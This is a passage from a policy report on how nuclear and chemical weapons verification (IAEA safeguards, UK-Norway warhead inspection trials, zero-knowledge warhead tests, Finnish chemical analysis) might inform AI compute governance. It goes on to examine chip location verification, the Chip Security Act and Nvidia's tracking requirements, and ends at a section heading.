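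The IAEA's board responded in 1997 by approving the Additional Protocol. A state that accepts it must also declare activities such as uranium mining, the manufacture of enrichment equipment, and some research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places, often at 24 hours' notice, and can wipe surfaces to collect microscopic particles that may show how highly a plant enriched uranium, even years after the work ended.

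In 1992, North Korea declared that it had separated plutonium only once, but the IAEA's analysis of samples suggested that it had done so several times. This discovery did not stop North Korea from announcing its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and testing a bomb in 2006. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) makes a similar point about Iran, where inspectors identified violations long before serious consequences followed. It also notes that the Additional Protocol gives inspectors only the access a state has agreed to. About 140 states have brought the protocol into force, but a state can refuse it.

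### Fuel and reactors with conditions attached

Most governments would have wanted something in return for letting foreign inspectors into their nuclear plants. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed an exchange in which countries would gain access to civil nuclear technology and a new international agency would help ensure that they did not use it for weapons. American law had blocked almost all nuclear cooperation since 1946. A new law in 1954 allowed exports to countries that promised to use them peacefully, and the agreements that followed generally gave American officials the right to inspect. The new agency, the IAEA, opened in 1957, and the United States gradually handed inspections over to it.

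The United States had leverage because its customers had few alternatives. Until the 1970s it supplied almost all the enriched uranium for reactors outside the communist countries. A reactor needs fresh fuel for decades, so the supplier could still put pressure on a customer long after selling the reactor.

The South Korean case shows what this could achieve. In the mid-1970s South Korea had a secret weapons programme and planned to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium. The United States threatened to withhold support for South Korea's civil reactors and warned that the alliance was at risk. South Korea cancelled the purchase in 1976. The nuclear trade and the alliance both contributed, but it is hard to say how much each mattered, and a supplier without troops in the country might have failed.

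India's first nuclear test, in 1974, exposed a weakness in the early agreements. The plutonium came from a research reactor supplied by Canada, which ran on heavy water supplied by the United States. India had promised to use both peacefully, but there were no effective inspections, and it called the test a peaceful explosion. The main exporting countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to set common conditions for sales. In 1978 the United States began requiring most customers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities, not just on what they had bought, and the group adopted the same rule in 1992. But in 2008 the United States persuaded the group to exempt India, which it had come to value as a partner.

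Pakistan's case shows that a supplier may also lack the will to use its leverage. The United States cut off aid in 1979 because Pakistan was importing enrichment technology. The United States wanted Pakistan's help after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan later that year, and it soon resumed the aid. American fuel was not essential to Pakistan's programme, which by then had designs stolen from a European enrichment company and was buying parts from firms in several countries.

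Scholars disagree about whether conditional supply did more good than harm. Matthew Fuhrmann found in *Spreading Temptation* (2009) that countries receiving civil nuclear assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes, particularly if they faced security threats. Such assistance trains engineers and builds facilities that a later government can use for weapons. Nicholas Miller replied in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that a nuclear power programme also makes a country easier to watch and gives it more to lose from sanctions. The two findings are compatible if supply makes a bomb easier to build but gives a government more reason not to build one.

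Miller (2014) argued in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* that the threat of sanctions works mainly on countries that depend on the United States. The threat keeps many of them from ever starting a weapons programme, so the record of imposed sanctions makes the policy look less effective than it is. Rebecca Davis Gibbons (2022) found in *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* that countries closer to the United States tended to join non-proliferation agreements sooner. American diplomats used inducements and pressure, and nuclear supply was only one of their tools.

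Safeguards made conditional supply more credible because a seller could learn whether a buyer was breaking the terms. But the leverage came from the reactors, the fuel and the alliance, and belonged to the states that controlled them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that states and the Nuclear Suppliers Group apply export controls, while the IAEA has no such power. An inspectorate for AI would likewise depend on governments that control the supply of chips.

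### How can a measurement reveal a warhead's design?

Safeguards inspectors can usually measure civil nuclear material directly, but warhead inspectors may have to confirm that a container holds a weapon without learning how the weapon works. Plutonium emits gamma rays at characteristic energies, which inspectors with a good detector can use to work out the mixture of isotopes. Further measurements can indicate the mass of the material and what surrounds it. These details could help another country design a bomb, and the NPT forbids states with nuclear weapons from helping others make them. So even a host willing to reveal its secrets could not hand over the data.

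An information barrier is a way round this problem. A closed device takes the detailed measurement, compares it with an agreed standard, shows the inspector only a pass or a fail, and then deletes the data. For example, a green light might mean that the container holds plutonium suitable for weapons.

Both the host and the inspector have good reason to distrust a device that checks warheads. The host fears that it might secretly store or transmit the measurements, and the inspector fears that the host has programmed it to pass an empty box. Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* describes both kinds of abuse. If one side builds the device alone, that side could cheat, and an independent manufacturer would have to convince both sides that neither had infiltrated it.

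Anyone left alone with the device could also alter it. The inspector wants to examine it just before and after the measurement, but the host will not let anyone take away a memory chip that has held warhead data. Plant (2019), in *The Disarmament Laboratory*, considers getting both sides to trust the device the main difficulty, more than detecting the nuclear material. This difficulty has limited what states will accept in practice. Plant notes that New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, used fairly crude radiation detectors, and only to confirm that an object was *not* nuclear.

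### The UK-Norway Initiative

In 2005, Britain offered to share its research on these problems with other NPT members. Norway accepted, and the two countries began joint research in 2007. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010), a paper by the two countries, describes this as the first time that a state with nuclear weapons and a state without them had worked together on verifying warhead dismantlement. Norway contributed four research organisations, including NORSAR, the seismic institute. Britain's main contributor was the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), which builds its warheads. VERTIC, a non-governmental organisation that specialises in verification, was an independent observer.

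The partners designed an information barrier together and built one prototype in each country. A gamma-ray detector fed its readings to a simple electronic unit made from standard commercial parts, which showed a red or green light. Before use, the inspector could ask the host to swap any module and could then examine the one removed. After use, the inspector could examine every module except the one that had processed the data.

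Britain and Norway tested the prototypes during an exercise in Norway in June 2009. They swapped roles to avoid passing on real secrets. The Norwegians played the hosts, from the nuclear-armed country of "Torland", and the British played inspectors from "Luvania", which had no nuclear weapons. The inspectors had to follow an "Odin" bomb as it was dismantled. Radioactive cobalt stood in for the plutonium.

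The hosts practised managed access, letting the inspectors into sensitive areas under agreed restrictions. They collected the inspectors' phones and watches, covered sensitive objects, supplied the notebooks, and read the notes afterwards. The inspectors searched rooms with radiation monitors for other hidden nuclear material, then sealed the rooms. They mixed glitter into the glue on each seal and photographed the random pattern, so that the hosts could not replace a seal without changing the pattern.

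The information barrier worked all four times the inspectors used it, and they were highly confident that they had followed the same object from start to finish. But seals peeled off painted walls, and the inspectors found it almost impossible to seal the vehicles properly. They sometimes outnumbered their escorts and could have taken measurements unsupervised. The hosts could also have hidden material among the covered tools, which the inspectors could not seal because the workers needed them.

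The exercise did not try to prove that the object had originally been an Odin bomb. A device that detects plutonium cannot distinguish a warhead from another object that contains it. Norway and the United Kingdom call this the initialization problem and had no technical solution. Documents about the bomb's history gave some reassurance, but the hosts had supplied them.

### What happened when Britain was the host?

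In December 2010 the partners held a more realistic exercise at AWE, with Norwegian inspectors and British hosts. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that organisers told the hosts to put security first and to volunteer little information. The hosts withheld the building's plans and would not explain how the bomb containers were made. Fire and explosives safety rules also limited where the inspectors could go and how they could communicate.

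The Norwegians left without a clear picture of the building. They could not identify possible routes for removing material or judge whether the host could trick the radiation detector. They had the technical knowledge to ask for what they needed, but the British decided what to show them. According to Plant, Norwegian participants still described the visit as a turning point because it convinced them that Britain's security concerns were genuine.

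The partners kept improving the information barrier, and in 2012 they tested it on real plutonium at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland. The new version checked whether the ratio of two plutonium isotopes was above an agreed threshold, to confirm that the plutonium was weapons-grade without revealing the exact mixture. They also wrote the software in two programming languages to find out which would be easier for a suspicious partner to check. They stressed that the device was a research tool and would be difficult to use in a real inspection.

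Plant, who then directed nuclear policy research at the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, assessed what Britain had gained. He found that the early years of the Norwegian project had built mutual understanding more than technology. Britain's parallel research with the United States did far more technical work, with much less publicity. In 2011, for instance, the two countries practised dismantling a realistic mock warhead that contained real fissile material. FAS's *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* adds that even in this exercise between close allies, participants' confidence in the process was easy to disrupt.

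The Norwegian project also had political uses in Britain. The Labour government wanted to keep the country's nuclear weapons, but many Labour MPs wanted to give them up, and in 2007 more than a quarter of Labour MPs voted against the government on the issue. Plant thinks that verification research helped ministers show that they still took disarmament seriously, although he rejects the cynical view that this was their only motive. Britain has made all its warhead reductions without verification, and the research has not led it to accept foreign inspection of them.

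Norway gained access to discussions previously closed to states without nuclear weapons. Norway and Britain later joined Sweden and the United States in a group that held a two-week exercise at a former British nuclear weapons base in 2017. Plant believes such cooperation now seems unremarkable largely because the Norwegian project succeeded. The project gave Norway and Britain influence over how states think about inspections, but they published the complete design of their information barrier, so neither could withhold it.

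### Comparing warheads without measuring them

A closed device full of sensitive data is difficult to trust. Glaser, Barak and Goldston argue in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that information barriers complicate inspections and may reduce confidence in the results. They designed a test that never records the sensitive data. It is a physical version of a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

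To illustrate the idea with marbles, suppose a host has two closed boxes with 60 marbles in each and wants to prove that they hold the same number without revealing it. The host secretly puts 40 marbles in each of two jars. The inspector chooses which jar goes with which box, and the host combines them out of sight. The inspector then counts 100 marbles in each pile. Both sides agreed on that total in advance, so the inspector learns only that the boxes match.

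If the second box held only 50 marbles, the host could try to cheat by filling one jar with 40 and the other with 50. This works only if the inspector happens to pair the fuller jar with the emptier box, which has a one in two chance of happening. If the test is repeated, the host's chance of guessing correctly five times in a row is 0.5^5, or about 3 per cent.

For a warhead, the inspector would shine a beam of neutrons through the object onto an array of detectors. More neutrons get through where there is less material, so the counts would normally form a picture of the inside. Glaser (2015) describes how the host would secretly load the detectors beforehand with the negative of that picture. The loaded count and the new count would add up to the same number at every point, apart from random variation:

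loaded count + neutrons that pass through = agreed maximum.

The detectors are tubes in which neutrons leave countable bubbles, so they need no electronics that either side could tamper with. In Glaser's simulations, the agreed maximum count was 5,000. A genuine warhead would produce a blank image, while a fake would leave a visible pattern. The inspector would randomly choose which set of detectors to use on the test warhead and which to use on a reference warhead known to be real. The counts loaded into the detectors need some random variation, or the amount of variation in the final image could reveal the warhead's shape.

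Glaser, Barak and Goldston calculated in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) that the method could reliably detect the removal of material from a warhead. Philippe and colleagues later demonstrated the comparison on physical objects, though not on real warheads, according to Cosmos' *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging*.

The method divides control sensibly, with the host keeping the secret and the inspector making the random choice, so each can protect its own interest without trusting the other. But the inspector still needs a genuine warhead for comparison, which is the initialization problem again. The inspector could choose one at random from a deployed missile, since a state is unlikely to arm its missiles with fakes. The host would have to allow this, and a zero-knowledge proof provides no way to compel it.

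### Finland's chemical detection methods

Smaller states had an earlier chance to shape inspections for chemical weapons. Finland began a research project on detecting these weapons in 1973, when a worldwide ban was still far off. Inspectors would need to identify traces of a weapon in soil, water or air, and laboratories in different countries would have to reach the same answer. A false result could lead to an innocent country being accused.

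The Finnish researchers and their successor institute, VERIFIN, produced 22 "Blue Books" on these methods between 1977 and 1994, according to VERIFIN's *Blue Book*. Finland presented them at the Geneva disarmament talks that produced the Chemical Weapons Convention. The earlier studies covered basic problems. Finland's *Systematic Identification of Chemical Warfare Agents; Identification of Non-Phosphorus Warfare Agents* (1982), for example, covered how to recognise particular families of chemical agents. By the end of the talks, the researchers were organising trials in which several laboratories analysed comparable samples. Finland's *International Interlaboratory Comparison (Round-Robin) Test for the Verification of Chemical Disarmament* (1992) used samples that imitated those from a military site.

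The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993. In November 1998, the Finnish institute VERIFIN became one of the first laboratories approved to analyse samples for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the convention's inspection rules. OPCW's *SAB Chair Foreword to VERIFN Workshop on Analysis of Chemical Warfare Agents* confirms this and credits VERIFIN with procedures for analysing samples during inspections. Finland's early investment has kept it involved for half a century, and VERIFIN published its latest Blue Book in 2023.

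Finland became useful but not indispensable. The convention requires at least two approved laboratories to analyse a sample taken off-site, which protects against error or bias and prevents any one country from controlling the result. Other laboratories also learned to do the same work from the Blue Books. The programme did not create much of an industry either, since Finland's foreign ministry still provides most of the institute's money, according to VERIFIN. In a speech for the project's fortieth anniversary in 2013, Tuomioja, then Finland's foreign minister, offered personnel and expertise for the OPCW's work in Syria. VERIFIN's record presumably gave the offer more weight.

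### Britain's practice inspections

The same negotiations had to settle how much access inspectors would have to sites that a state had not declared. Under a proposal for challenge inspections, one state could demand an inspection of almost any place in another. British officials worried that inspectors looking for chemical weapons would learn about nuclear ones, so they inspected their own sites to see whether this would happen.

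The Ministry of Defence completed six practice inspections over two years. A junior defence minister told Parliament in November 1990 that they were meant to test whether Britain could prove its compliance while protecting its secrets, and to provide lessons for the Chemical Weapons Convention negotiations in Geneva (Hansard, *HC Deb 29 November 1990 vol 181 c482W*, 1990). Britain had presented its first paper on the practice inspections at Geneva in June 1989 (Hansard, *HC Deb 19 June 1989 vol 155 c33W*, 1989). It followed with a 25-page analysis in July 1990 (United Kingdom, *Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, 1990).

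Cooper (1990), who was a technical adviser to the British delegation, explains in *Inspections on Request* what the officials learned. In the early trials, the hosts made the inspectors argue for access to one place after another. This frustrated the inspectors, especially when they finally got into a building and found it empty, and made them more suspicious. The officials responded with a method called random selective access. At an air force base that stored nuclear weapons, the hosts let the inspectors choose 20 per cent of the bunkers to enter. The hosts could not steer them away from a particular bunker, and the inspectors never saw enough to learn how many weapons the base held.

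The hosts used the same method in a building where Britain developed parts for nuclear weapons. They divided it into about 40 zones, let the inspectors choose up to 20 per cent of them, and covered sensitive equipment. One inspector was a nuclear scientist, but Cooper says the team could not work out the building's purpose.

Cooper was too optimistic in thinking that the free choice of zones practically ruled out hidden chemical weapons. Suppose that the inspectors choose 8 of 40 zones and recognise a chemical weapon whenever they enter a zone that contains one.

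| Zones containing chemical weapons | Chance that inspectors find any |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 5 | 69% |
| 10 | 92% |

A host with one small stockpile would probably escape. As with samples of computing records, random choice works better against a large violation.

Other countries followed Britain's example. France ran its first trial at an army ammunition depot in June 1990, and Britain and Germany reported on two joint inspections in February 1991, according to documents listed in CBW Events' *United Kingdom and the Chemical Weapons Convention negotiations*. The final treaty allows challenge inspections and lets hosts use managed access to protect unrelated secrets. Other countries also argued for this compromise, but Britain could show negotiators how the procedures had worked at some of its most sensitive sites.

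The trials also gave AWE its first real experience of verification, which Plant sees as part of the background to its later warhead research. Their diplomatic effect was less lasting. No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, despite several accusations of cheating. Britain later promoted similar inspections for biological weapons, but the negotiations collapsed.

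Milton proposes that Britain run comparable experiments in its AI data centres. The chemical trials support this in one important respect. Britain needed no other country's agreement to begin them, and it learned what it could safely reveal before a treaty required it to reveal anything.

### Which safeguards tools carry over to AI?

Krawec looked at 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states and asked whether each could have a counterpart for AI. She considered how technically difficult each counterpart would be, whether countries would have to cooperate, who would want to use it, and how soon it could be ready. She discussed three tools in detail.

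| IAEA tool | Possible AI version | Krawec's feasibility rating |
|---|---|---|
| Database of public information | Public database of model releases, company statements, patents and chip shipments | High |
| Voluntary reporting | Extra disclosures by AI companies about incidents, compute use and outside audits | Medium |
| Physical inventory list | Confidential list of the chips and other hardware in each data centre | Low |

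The IAEA's database collects news, scientific papers and other public material twice a day, and analysts check the entries for the countries they follow. A research group could build something similar for AI without anyone's permission. It would help inspectors decide where to look, but finding nothing in it would be weak evidence that a government had no secret project. Voluntary reports have the same limitation, because a company can leave out whatever it wants to hide.

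The hardware list would be the most useful of the three for enforcing a limit on compute, and inspectors could check it by counting the chips. Krawec rates it low, however, because no international body has the authority to demand such a list. The IAEA got comparable authority from a treaty that many states joined partly to gain access to nuclear technology. Krawec suggests the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, which helps countries in good standing use nuclear technology, as a possible model to study for AI.

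Other safeguards tools depend on the physical properties of nuclear material and have no direct AI equivalent. For example, material accounting may reveal that someone has removed plutonium from a plant, because less of it remains there. The same method can work for chips but not for AI models, because copying a model leaves the original in place.

Computation also leaves no material trace comparable to the particles that contradicted North Korea's declaration. If State B finished a prohibited training run, deleted the records and reused the chips for other work, an inspector who arrived a year later could not detect the run by swabbing a server. Electricity records might show that the chips had been busy, but not what they had computed. AI inspectors would need trustworthy monitoring equipment in place before the violation, because a delay that a nuclear inspector might overcome could allow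 the evidence of an AI violation to be permanently lost.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* identifies another difference. A nuclear inspector can count centrifuges without being able to build them, but judging what an advanced AI model can do may require expertise close to that of its developers. This difference matters more for rules about dangerous capabilities than for rules about the number of chips. A small inspectorate could learn to check a hardware list fairly quickly, but to test the most capable models it would have to recruit people the AI companies also want to hire, and probably get the companies' cooperation.

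## Can the United States gain leverage by tracking exported chips?

American companies design most of the world's advanced AI chips, so the United States can attach conditions to their sale, much as it did with reactors and fuel under Atoms for Peace. Since 2022 it has restricted exports of the best chips, chiefly to keep them out of China. But a condition is worth little if the seller can't tell whether the buyer is keeping it. The Commerce Department has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first sale, according to Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, who spoke to AI Frontiers for *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

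Enough chips could be diverted to matter. In March 2026 American prosecutors alleged that an intermediary in Southeast Asia had bought about $2.5 billion of servers over two years. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) reports their allegation that about $510 million of equipment had gone on to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. Assuming, for illustration, that each chip and its share of the server cost $40,000, that would be about 12,750 chips, more than the 10,000 State B needed for its undeclared training run.

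Nobody has a good estimate of the value of restricted chips that have reached China. The authorities believe it is billions of dollars. The research group C4ADS could trace only $13.4 million worth through regional trade routes between 2022 and 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Nvidia, which sells most of these chips, told MIT Technology Review that the known diversion was insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already has.

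### Timing a chip's reply

The most widely discussed form of location verification works by timing. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond and have to go both ways, so

maximum distance in kilometres = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2.

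A 10-millisecond round trip therefore means the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. The table applies the formula to a server in Singapore, about 2,600 kilometres from Shenzhen, China.

| Round trip | Maximum distance from Singapore | Could the chip be in Shenzhen? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 milliseconds | 200 km | No |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,000 km | No |
| 20 milliseconds | 2,000 km | No |
| 40 milliseconds | 4,000 km | Yes |

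The result is a maximum distance, not a position, because some of the measured time may be delay. Cables rarely run straight, and network equipment and the chip itself take time to respond. If these delays took up 4 of the 10 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 600 kilometres away, but the server can't separate delay from travel time. Each millisecond of delay adds 100 kilometres to the maximum distance. A verifier can reduce the problem by repeating the test and keeping the fastest reply, since delay can only make a chip look farther away.

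More landmarks also help. Suppose a second server, in Bangkok, receives a reply in 8 milliseconds, which puts the chip within 800 kilometres. Bangkok and Singapore are about 1,430 kilometres apart, so the two circles overlap in an area about 370 kilometres wide and 1,100 kilometres long. This area is too large to identify the building the chip is in, but it lies entirely outside China.

The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* points out that a smuggler who slows a chip's replies only enlarges the area where the chip could be. Honest owners therefore have a reason to answer quickly, and persistent slowness is suspicious. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* concludes that estimating location from reply times is much less precise than GPS but harder to falsify.

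Radio and laser signals can exceed the speed limit in the formula, since they travel through air at about 300 kilometres per millisecond. A cautious verifier would therefore count a 10-millisecond reply as coming from within 1,500 kilometres. Shenzhen is farther than that from Singapore, so a reply that fast to a landmark in Singapore would still rule it out. But Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from the Chinese border, and a server there would need to reply in about one millisecond to rule out China. Some countries would need several landmarks close to their data centres.

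The test locates the chip's secret key, not necessarily the chip itself. A smuggler can't use another computer near the server to answer for the chip without the key, because that computer couldn't produce the right signature. But if someone extracted the key, the other computer could answer correctly while the chip might be anywhere. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware. Their method re-identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

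*The Chip Security Act*, a paper from the Foundation for American Innovation that supports tracking, concedes that software checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware would be, but argues that a smuggler supplying a large data centre would have to fake the locations of many thousands of chips. This argument is reasonable if faking each chip's location takes separate work, but much weaker if a single software flaw lets the smuggler fake them all.

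### Would inspections or sworn declarations work better?

A government could instead require owners to swear that their chips are where they should be. This is the least intrusive option, but it is useful mainly because prosecutors can punish a false declaration. Smugglers already falsify paperwork. On 1 October 2026, American authorities arrested a man they accused of sending servers worth more than $300 million to China with documents for Malaysia and Singapore, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026).

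Inspectors can look inside the servers, but visits are labour-intensive, and a host can mislead the inspectors. Prosecutors in the $2.5 billion case say the smugglers showed inspectors replica servers. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes the replicas as non-functional equipment that let buyers pass an audit while the real chips went elsewhere. A timing test would have exposed the replicas immediately, because they contained no working chips to sign a reply. Conversely, an inspector could find that a chip answering the test from Malaysia was missing from its server.

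In September 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, published a comparison by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. They judged timing and physical inspection the two best methods. A companion analysis found timing more cost-effective, according to CSET's *export controls* page, and concluded that the most effective system would probably combine it with a small number of inspections.

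If a company had moved chips out of one in every fifty sites, inspectors who visited ten sites at random would have about an 18 per cent chance of noticing. A timing system can check every connected chip every day, so inspectors can visit sites with odd results and check at random that the system itself is working.

Neither method is much use while a chip is in transit or storage, because a chip without power can't reply. A chip that doesn't reply may have been smuggled, delayed in shipping or kept as a spare. Regulators would have to set a deadline for a chip's first reply and decide what to do if it later stops replying.

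### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a House version the same month. The bill would require the most advanced chips to carry "chip security mechanisms" before export, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, and exporters would have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The bill would accept inspections, sworn declarations or signals, according to Infobae, so a company could comply without adding any new function to its chips.

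The industry resisted from the start. In 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* disputes this, citing open sales of restricted chips in Shenzhen. *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (Hoefer, 2025) argues that tracking would burden honest companies while smugglers found ways around it, and that a system holding the location of every advanced chip would attract attackers. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill, saying its requirements were untested and might be unworkable.

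Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor of the House bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in private talks that they could meet the requirements, though they never put this in writing. Nvidia has not confirmed it. According to AI Frontiers, the chips already have the hardware to communicate, and a firmware update could add the timing function. Some of the objections therefore seem to be more about cost and precedent than feasibility.

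The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026. In June its Republican sponsor, Bill Huizenga, drafted a more cautious amendment, which the House Rules Committee (2026) published. It would have the government first assess which mechanisms could reliably detect diversion, what they would cost and how to encourage companies to adopt them. The amendment covers illegally "accessed" chips as well as diverted ones, so it addresses a wider problem than location.

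In November, Infobae described the Chip Security Act as one of three measures the Senate was considering for the annual defence bill. By the end of that month the Senate's version of the bill included the act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. The Trump administration had discussed the chip measures with lawmakers but had not endorsed them. On 3 December, Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* reported that Congress was still deciding. The head of a group that campaigns on AI safety guessed that the chance of at least a couple of the measures passing was as high as 65 per cent.

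The bill would not give the government a way to switch off a smuggled chip. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill explicitly forbids kill switches, but the clause it quotes says only that nothing in the bill should count as requiring them. Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year that would use the technology for enforcement as well as verification, by requiring an advanced chip to confirm that it had a valid licence before it could operate.

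### What did Nvidia agree to on 30 November?

In December 2025, before Congress acted, Nvidia revealed an optional program that estimated a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. The company made the tool, Fleet Intelligence, generally available in May 2026, and NVIDIA (2026) presented it as a way for operators to monitor and improve large groups of chips. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, thought it unlikely to do much against smuggling because customers could decline to install it.

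In early November 2026, Nvidia reportedly began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to use the tool if they wanted to become official partners, who get Nvidia's endorsement and preferred access to scarce chips. On 30 November, shortly before Congress questioned Huang, Nvidia said it would also require the tool at some overseas cloud providers that specialise in AI computing. These providers will use it to show American auditors which chips they have and where, and Nvidia will also visit customers after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

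The tool is an open-source program that runs on the customer's servers, reads data from the chips and sends it to a cloud service run by Nvidia. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the tool works with three generations of chips, but only the two newest, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, can prove cryptographically that their components are genuine. Older Hopper chips, including the H100, provide weaker evidence.

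Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips. That is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's count, although the count includes other companies' chips and many that never left the United States. Nvidia has not set a deadline for the new requirement or explained how auditors will check locations. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company hasn't disclosed any penalties either. The most likely penalty is commercial, because a provider that refuses to comply could lose its place in the queue for chips.

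Nvidia's power to demand verification therefore came from its supply of chips, not from the verification itself. Its customers want the chips more than they object to the software.

### What can the United States buy with chips?

Tracking could still add to American leverage by making some sales safe enough to offer. Suppose that a sale is worth 10 to the United States if the chips stay with the approved buyer but costs 30 if they reach China. With a 30 per cent chance of diversion, the expected value is

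0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2,

and the United States should refuse. If tracking cuts the chance of diversion to 10 per cent, the value rises to 6. The United States can now offer the chips and ask for something in return. (All these numbers are invented.)

How much the seller can ask for depends on the buyer's alternatives, as it does with a verification tool. If American chips are worth 10 to the buyer and the best other chips are worth 6, the buyer should accept conditions that make the deal worth up to 4 less. Tracking is one of those conditions. If fear of surveillance makes the deal worth 2 less to the buyer, the United States can only add other conditions that lower its value by up to 2 more.

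A supplier can win concessions when buyers have few alternatives, as the United States has in the Gulf. In 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, after American officials pressed G42 to reduce its links with China. G42 agreed to remove equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales of advanced chips to G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, in quantities equivalent to up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements.

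G42's break with Huawei was a real change of policy by a company close to its government, and fits the definition of leverage better than almost anything Norway or Sweden achieved with seismology. But the United States obtained it before anyone had made location tracking compulsory. Tracking could help to show that G42 is keeping its chips where it promised, but the United States secured that promise through the chips themselves and the political relationship. In return, the Gulf states could offer money and energy for data centres that American companies want to use.

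Some proposals would make this kind of bargain routine. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, suggests certifying chips that can report their location and use without revealing sensitive data, and tightening controls only on less secure chips. Chipmakers would then compete to make verifiable products. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues that honest buyers might benefit too, since they could use location reports to prove that they had not passed their chips to anyone else. This would answer Hoefer's complaint about the burden on honest companies, but only if governments accepted the reports in place of other paperwork.

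The Pax Silica declaration of November 2026 gives the United States a group of partners that might agree to common conditions. Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom signed it with the United States, according to Anews. Several of them host many American chips or sit on the trade routes that smugglers use. The signatories agreed to set up working groups on issues such as supply chains and security, which falls well short of letting American auditors locate their chips. They also called for reducing excessive dependencies, and a government that takes this seriously may want to depend less on American chips as well as Chinese minerals.

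### Why does China distrust tracked chips?

China, the policy's largest target, has reacted with suspicion. In the summer of 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over "serious security issues" with the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could be located and shut down remotely, according to a report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025). Nvidia denies that its chips contain backdoors, which are hidden ways for outsiders to gain access.

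The regulator presented no public proof, and it may have wanted to push Chinese companies towards domestic chips. But the accusation was easy to believe because Congress was considering a bill on location tracking at the time. Foster's proposed licence check would strengthen the accusation, since whoever controls the licence could stop the chip from operating.

Other buyers could draw the same conclusion. A Fudan University analysis of American licence conditions treats location verification as part of monitoring that could last for a chip's whole life, on top of detailed checks on the buyer's ownership and funds. A customer in the Gulf or Southeast Asia that expects its relations with Washington to worsen may reasonably ask what the monitoring will require in ten years. Open-source software that only reads data helps, but the data still go to an American company.

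Buyers can act on these fears only if they have another supplier. Huawei is the obvious alternative, and according to CSIS it allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from Taiwan's TSMC through front companies. CSET reports that Chinese companies are steadily gaining market share in chipmaking tools, but that lithography remains one of their weakest areas. The United States is trying to preserve that weakness through the Match Act, another measure in the Senate's defence bill, which would press the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment for China. If it succeeds, American chips will remain hard to replace for longer, but it will put some strain on relations with the allies whose companies lose the business.

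Selling chips to China may not keep it dependent on American technology either. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow exports of the H200, a more powerful chip than the H20. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) found that the sales would help Chinese AI companies in the short term but did not appear to be changing China's drive to build its own chips and software. By August 2026 Nvidia's revenue from sales to Chinese data centres was near zero, according to The Standard, so Washington can't gain much leverage by threatening to end them.

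Chinese companies still want American chips. They have continued to rent them abroad, and some have allegedly bought them from smugglers. The Chinese government seems more willing than its companies to do without American hardware. The United States therefore has some influence over what the companies can build, but much less over what the government will agree to.

### Rented computing and chips already sold

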